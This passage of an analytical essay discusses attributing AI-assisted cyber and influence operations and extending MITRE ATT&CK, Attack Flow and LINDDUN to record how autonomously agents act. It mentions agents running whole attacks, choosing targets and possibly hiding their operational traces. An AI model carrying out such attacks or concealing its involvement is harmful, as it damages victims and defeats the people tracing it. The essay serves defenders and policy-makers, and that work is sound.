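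Other technical clues to an attacker's identity may also become less reliable. Analysts sometimes link intrusions to a known group because the techniques match, but groups that download the same attack software will look more alike. Fluent language is weaker evidence of who wrote a message when an operator who knows no Arabic can use AI to write in a Syrian dialect.

To identify who is behind an operation, investigators can still use its targets, working hours and infrastructure, as well as human mistakes and secret intelligence. GTG-20006's interest in Ukrainian officials and drone suppliers is better evidence of its likely sponsor than the quality of its code. But targeting is not conclusive, as the case of the Changsha students showed.

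This also affects the first case, GTG-1002, which Anthropic described in 2025 as well-resourced and professionally coordinated. The company's later finding weakens its attribution to China if Anthropic relied on that impression, but the attribution may be as strong as before if it was based on account data or intelligence from partners. Anthropic has not published the basis, so outsiders cannot tell which applies. A lack of sophistication does not rule out a state actor either, since the Chinese security desks mostly asked Claude for translations and summaries.

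### Should the frameworks change?

Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that span the existing tactics, for behaviour such as running a whole attack through an agent or letting the agent choose targets. Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE. The company sells AI models and would benefit if everyone adopted its terminology, but it has records of misuse that few others can see.

MITRE has already made smaller changes. The April edition of ATT&CK added C0062, a technique for querying public AI services, and LAMEHUG, malicious software that consults a language model while it runs, according to Hermes Codex's *CTI Analysis* (2026). The same analysis links LAMEHUG to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The October edition added more AI techniques and a campaign entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. These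 additions record that attackers used AI, but not how independently the AI acted.

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense develops Attack Flow, a project separate from ATT&CK that could help analysts show the order of events by linking evidence from an incident into a sequence. If analysts also recorded who or what decided on each step, and when, they could show how autonomous and fast an attack was without changing ATT&CK's list of techniques.

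The case against new categories is that the techniques are old, as CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) holds. This view is sound for someone protecting a network, because an unpatched server needs the same repair whether a person or an agent finds it. *The Kill Chain Rises from the Dead*, an essay on the April edition, suggests that Anthropic's Mythos may help make defence along the kill chain practical at last.

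Victims also often cannot tell whether an agent or a person carried out a step, so analysts might fill in a new category by guessing. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which agents used standard tools but left distinct operational traces. If such traces prove reliable, defenders could use their own evidence to record when agents were involved, though attackers may learn to hide the traces.

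CISA's argument is less convincing for AI companies and governments, because a list of familiar techniques gives them little help in deciding which users to investigate first or how quickly defenders must respond. They could keep ATT&CK's categories and add fields for autonomy, pace and human approval, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer.

Influence operations raise a similar problem. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits campaigns designed to go viral, but not those that build relationships or become part of a community. It proposes a replacement that also covers conversations between individuals and AI, and information inherent in the models. The Breakout Scale's limits would matter for the Emirati operation, which prepared testimony for a small diplomatic audience, because a speech that persuades a few delegates may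 achieve its purpose without spreading further.

LINDDUN, a method developed at KU Leuven in Belgium for finding privacy threats in software, is a better starting point for describing Lakana 360 than any of these frameworks, which small additions would not make suitable. Its categories include linking records, identifying people, detecting that someone has done something, and failing to comply with the law. Lakana 360 does all four when it follows a voice across SIM cards, matches people with the biometric register, flags those who use a VPN and skips the warrant check. Although engineers normally use LINDDUN to remove the kinds of threats that the consultant in Bamako was building in, outside investigators could use it as a checklist of what a surveillance system does to people. They would need to add who authorised the system and which court or inspector could stop it.
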